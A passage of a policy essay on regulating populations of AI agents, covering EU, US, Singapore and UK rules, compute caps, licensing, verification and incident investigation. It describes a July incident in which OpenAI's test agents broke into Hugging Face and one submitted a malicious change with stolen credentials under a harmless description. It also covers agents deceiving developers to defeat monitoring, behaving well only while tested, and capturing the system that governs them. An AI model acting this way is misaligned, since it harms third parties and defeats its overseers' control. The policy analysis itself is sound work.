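Companies were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty in late July, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duty will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

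The amending law also narrows the definition of "safety function", a term that helps determine whether a system counts as high-risk. A system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for efficiency, automation or convenience do not qualify. A thousand agents that buy electricity at the lowest price could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even if their combined behaviour could destabilise a power grid.

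Article 14 applies to one system at a time. A fleet that a company buys as a single product might count as one system, but agents from different companies that interact in a market would not. The Act also exempts most research and testing before release, which is when the July attack happened. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have also had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents, but these duties apply to the model rather than to the groups its copies may form.

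### American state laws and federal promises

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as their common elements. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

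California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. This makes SB 53 more relevant than most AI laws to fleets of agents that developers run internally.

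Its reporting duty is narrower. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July attack is the best-documented loss of control so far, but it injured nobody, and outside investigators found only weak signs that agents were trying to deceive people. OpenAI could therefore have argued that the law didn't require it to report the attack.

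New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting period to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July as the first state law to require such audits. Auditors could find a missing monitor before an attack exposes it if they are allowed to examine how a company runs its agents, but they might miss it if they check only whether the company followed its published framework.

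At the federal level, companies have mostly made promises. An executive order of June 2026 lets the government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, but Newsday notes that developers may decline. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is also voluntary, and nobody can compel a company to stay in it. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If those standards cover agents that a company runs for its own research, they could fill part of the gap that the July tests exposed.

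### Singapore's framework and the UK regulators' letter

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The voluntary framework advises organisations that deploy agents to limit each agent's tools and data in advance, choose the points at which a person must approve an action, and make named people responsible. It also recommends testing agents both individually and together. Testing them together comes closer to addressing the oversight of large populations than the American state laws do, but an organisation can normally arrange such tests only for agents it controls.

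The UK has relied on existing law. On 16 November, DRCF (2026), a forum of the country's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, published a letter to ministers setting out what the regulators expect of firms that bring personal AI agents to market. According to KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026), which relies on two published summaries, firms must meet their legal obligations before launch, leave users in control, and keep their agents from undermining the resilience of the systems they connect to. The last expectation could apply to a large population of agents, because the combined traffic of many individually harmless agents can make a bank's website fail.

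The letter creates no new duties. It follows DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), an October statement on how existing law applies to these agents. Relying on existing law lets regulators act now, with the powers and staff they already have. But one agent can fall under several regulators, and Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* observes that such overlaps expose gaps that sector-by-sector regulation was not built to address. Loosemore also notes in *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) that, as far as he knows, no senior figure in government has published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf.

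In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, the UK's AI minister announced work on how government should respond when agents cause serious harm (Narayan, 2026). The minister also said the government was considering how to strengthen a cybersecurity bill to cover loss-of-control risks, including by having organisations report near misses. A duty to report near misses would suit agents better than California's definition, since the July attack was serious mainly because it showed what could happen.

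### Harm without a single author

Suppose four companies use AI agents to trade electricity. Each company has tested its own agent and followed every instruction from its model's developer. The agents' reactions to one another's bids then make demand swing sharply, causing a blackout that kills 60 people, even though no agent had a fault that its owner could have found without the other companies.

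The deaths exceed California's threshold of 50, but under that law a risk is catastrophic only if a frontier model helps with weapons of mass destruction, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision. The agents did none of these; they only made bad bids. The EU's oversight duty might not apply either, because the agents' purpose was to save money. Competition law would help little, since it mostly covers agreements between firms and these firms made none.

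| Rule | Force in December 2026 | What it attaches to | Reach over a population |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding later, from December 2027 or August 2028 | A system in a high-risk use, which may be a single agent | Only a group that counts as one system |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Binding | A single model | Indirect, through the developer's risk assessment |
| California SB 53 | Binding | A large developer and its models | One developer's internal use |
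| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Binding from January 2027 | A large developer and its models | Depends on the developer's framework or audit |
| White House accord | Voluntary | A company that signed | That company's own agents, if the standards cover them |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | An organisation's agents | Agents that the organisation can test together |
| UK regulators' letter | Restates binding law | Personal agents and the firms behind them | Effects on the systems that agents connect to |

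The gap is smallest where a regulator already oversees a whole market. An electricity regulator can set technical rules for every participant, whether the bids come from people or agents, and stock exchanges already have common circuit breakers. No authority has that role on the open internet, where the gap is largest. Senator Warner's registry bill would identify more of the companies involved, and liability law could divide the cost of the blackout, but neither makes anyone responsible for monitoring how the agents interact.

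### Agents too dangerous to test

In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argued that governments should refuse to permit certain agents that developers train by reward to plan over long periods. A capable enough agent of this kind might find that the surest way to keep receiving reward is to prevent people from interfering, and tests can't reliably rule this out. An agent that recognises a test can behave well until it is over. Giving the agent a real opportunity to escape human control would be dangerous, because it might succeed.

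Regulators would therefore have to estimate, before anyone built the agent, which combinations of computing power, underlying models and training methods could produce a dangerously capable planner. Developers would have to report when they held those resources, and the law would forbid them to build such an agent.

The July attack supports the warning that tests can do harm, since OpenAI was measuring its agents' abilities when they broke into another company. It gives less support to the worry about hidden intentions, because those agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, though agents with more foresight might not.

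The limit would be hard to set. Companies already sell agents that carry out tasks of more than eight hours, so a strict limit would ban products that many people use, while a loose one might take effect too late. A limit on each agent could also miss planning by a group, since agents that each plan a few hours ahead might together keep a project going for months. The July group outlasted many of its members.

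### Limits on computing power

Every agent needs computer chips, and a regulator can find chips more easily than programs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why chips are a useful point of control: large data centres are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, officials can count chips, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones.

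Most compute rules, including California's threshold, apply to training. A limit on agent populations has to cover the computing power used to run finished models. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed capping both, at 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one.

A rough calculation shows what the second cap would mean for agents. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce it. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second therefore needs about 10¹³ operations per second, so the cap would allow

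10²⁰ / 10¹³ = 10 million agents

if the hardware wasted nothing. At a more realistic efficiency of 10%, it would still allow a million. Aguirre's aim was to restrain a single very powerful system, and the cap might do that, but it would permit populations far larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face.

On the same assumptions, 1,200 agents running at once need about 120 Nvidia H100 chips, or 15 ordinary AI servers. A cap low enough to prevent such a group would affect thousands of universities and businesses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, drafted an international agreement in 2025 that comes close to such a cap. It would require owners to register any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s, enough to run about 160 of these agents, and to let it be monitored.

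Efficiency gains would weaken any fixed limit on computing power. If the computing power an agent needs halves every year, the same limit allows 32 times as many agents after five years. The limit would also apply equally to a thousand agents assisting medical researchers and a thousand agents carrying out attacks, because the number of chips doesn't reveal what the agents are doing. Compute limits seem better suited to preventing sudden growth to millions of agents than small dangerous groups. They would also give a government time to apply other measures, since a population can't double every ten minutes without hardware to run on.

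### Private regulators with a public licence

Governments may lack the expertise to write detailed rules for agents, and any rules they write may soon be out of date. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that a government set the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious incidents, and license private regulators that can show they are able to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator and obey its rules. The regulators would compete to develop better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any whose clients did too much harm.

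This approach could suit populations of agents if a regulator supervised their whole market. The regulator could see data from every participant that they won't share with one another, and could update its monitors monthly without new legislation.

But AI companies would choose and pay their own regulators, and might prefer lenient ones. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to many bad mortgage investments. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to revoke regulators' licences, which works best when failures are frequent enough to measure. If a careful regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year and a careless regulator's clients have a 1% chance, the careless regulator still has a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years, against 99% for the careful one. The government would have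 to judge regulators by near misses and by tests with planted faults.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled such markets in *Both Eyes Open* (2023) and found that paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour can backfire. Companies adapt to how closely a regulator is looking, so the regulator catches less and has less reason to invest in better methods. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding payment when they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. The government then needs its own way to discover what they missed, which requires some of the expertise that the system was meant to spare it.

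### A ban, and how to check that others keep it

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Davenport's proposal to outlaw large swarms would restrict the number of agents instead of their abilities.

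The case for a ban on superintelligence rests on the risk that a failure would be irreversible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how to give such a system the goals its makers intend, and that people may get no second attempt after a failure. If so, people would give up some years of benefits by waiting but could lose everything by going ahead. Even someone who puts the chance of permanent disaster at 5% has a strong reason to wait if they think ten years of research could halve it.

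People who accept that risk can still oppose a pause by one country. If Americans stop and others continue, the first superintelligent system may come from a less careful developer. A pause would also harm people who go without better medicine in the meantime. The ban is also hard to define. Reason magazine argued in November that the Sanders–Casar bill would criminalise AI that people already use. A narrower definition might miss a patchwork AGI, in which every agent is legal and only the group has the forbidden abilities. To enforce the ban against a patchwork, regulators would have to test groups of agents, and no regulator yet has an accepted way to do that.

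An international agreement would answer the objection about rivals if each country could check that the others were complying. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits training above 10²⁴ operations and keeps large clusters of chips in monitored facilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues warn that some of the technology doesn't exist yet or still needs rigorous testing. Narayan told Parliament in October that the UK would explore how its hardware expertise could help with verification.

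Inspectors can detect large training runs more easily than groups of agents. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for forbidden training. If inspectors can always recognise misuse, checking 300 chips at random gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10,000. If the country instead uses 120 chips to run a forbidden group of agents, inspectors would have to check about 25,000 chips for the same chance. A treaty could therefore limit the capability of new models more reliably than the number of agents run on existing ones.

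Past arms treaties show why verification matters. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining. Nuclear test bans have fared better, partly because seismic stations can detect explosions from abroad. AI agents are harder to monitor from outside, because a data centre's heat and power use don't reveal whether its agents are designing medicines or trying to break into a bank's computers.

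### Who investigates when agents go wrong

Even a strict law will miss some failures, and regulators need to learn from them. Soon after the July attack, METR proposed that AI companies log incidents in which agents act against people's intentions and examine the worst ones thoroughly. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would ask about the agents' behaviour, including which safeguards were active, whether agents colluded or deceived people, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned fix would remove it.

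Independent researchers would lead these investigations or review them in depth. METR wants them to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without part of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower inquiry first.

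METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this. OpenAI planned two days of on-site access, then invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in the data. They studied only 7 to 13 July, although agents had compromised OpenAI's own systems before and after that week. They could not query the research model that ran about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and restricted access. So they could not rerun events with, say, a clearer instruction or a way to contact staff, which might have shown why so few agents refused.

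The investigators also depended on OpenAI to pay for the computing behind their AI analysis, which would have cost about $400,000 at public prices. The model that did most of the reading could be too lenient. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a Hugging Face program under a harmless description. The AI summary of the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI review then suggested that the first had overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the change.

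Critics object that OpenAI set the questions, could redact the report and gained good publicity from calling it independent. Some want a neutral body with powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and a law that makes companies submit to it after a serious incident. The NTSB, which investigates air accidents, can demand records and testimony, and it publishes its findings without the airline's permission. Aircraft makers contribute technical staff because they know their machines best, but the NTSB writes the conclusions.

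An AI equivalent of the NTSB would help oversee agent populations because it could demand logs from every company whose agents took part in an incident, which no company can do to another. It could also order companies to preserve models as well as records. Trout and colleagues describe an incentive to bury findings, which could be reduced by a rule like the American law that keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. Victims would still need another route to the underlying facts, or the rule would shield negligent companies.

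The comparison with aviation has limits. Unlike aircraft wreckage, a copy of a model that attacked a company could do further harm if someone stole it from the investigators. Working on the developer's premises would reduce that danger but make the investigators more dependent on the developer. Many people with the right skills also work for AI companies or hope to. Still, the main restrictions in July came from the terms of access rather than technical obstacles, and a legislature could change those terms.

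The METR and Redwood inquiry was still far better than having only OpenAI's account, because it corrected OpenAI's explanation of why the agents attacked. OpenAI had no legal duty to allow the inquiry. If companies expect every published finding to bring more criticism, fewer may volunteer for outside investigation, which is a reason to make it compulsory in the worst cases.

### Central controls and who might capture them

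Almost every strict proposal gives some central body a lot of power. A licensing office decides who may build advanced agents, a compute authority can cut off the agents' hardware, and the operator of an agent market can exclude anyone from it. These powers could prevent a catastrophe, but they could also cause one if a small group used them to take control permanently.

A government is the most obvious candidate to abuse these powers. In October UK ministers proposed a new clause for the cybersecurity bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The case for such powers is that a dangerous model can cross borders in seconds, and that a government without them must trust the companies. But an official who can stop any company's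 agents for safety can also threaten a newspaper or an opposition party that depends on those agents. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports that peers have requested emergency shutdown powers, which raise the same concern.

A few large developers could capture the controls more quietly, by helping to write licensing rules that only they can afford to meet. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a more extreme danger, that a leader with exclusive access to very capable agents might need far fewer people to seize power. Such leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some refuse. Strict limits on who may run large populations of agents could increase the danger, because no one outside the permitted few would have comparable abilities.

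Agents might also gain control of the system that governs them. If a single system had governed every company's agents in July, a breach like the one at OpenAI could have affected them all. An authority that uses AI to sort alerts and draft decisions could be vulnerable even without a breach, particularly if its model came from the same family as the agents it regulates.

Spreading control among many authorities avoids a single point of capture but can prevent action. If ten authorities must all agree to halt a dangerous population, and each independently has a 90% chance of recognising the danger, they will order a halt only 35% of the time. If any one of them can order a halt, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly ordering one during a false alarm, 40% of false alarms will stop everyone's agents. If six of the ten must agree, they will halt the dangerous population 99.8% of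 the time and wrongly order a halt in about three false alarms in a million.

As with monitors, those figures hold only if the authorities' errors are independent, which is unlikely if all ten receive the same company's logs or ask the same model for advice. Six authorities also take longer to consult than one, and some would have to act at night or across borders. People who distrust any central authority sometimes want everyone to be able to run capable open-weight models, so that no government or company can dominate the rest. That protects against one form of tyranny, but if those models' agents became dangerous together, the owners would have no shared way to stop them.

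A government could also divide the work instead of duplicating it, with one body monitoring agents, a second deciding on a halt, a third operating the switch, and a court reviewing every order afterwards. Someone who captured the monitoring body could suppress an alert but couldn't order a shutdown. Capturing the body that operates the switch would allow immediate damage, but the other bodies would notice. This would be slower than a single command centre, and it depends on the three bodies having different staff, suppliers and AI models. Baker and colleagues similarly call for guardrails against abuse and concentration of power in their verification systems, because equipment that can confirm what a foreign data centre is running could also let a government watch its own citizens.
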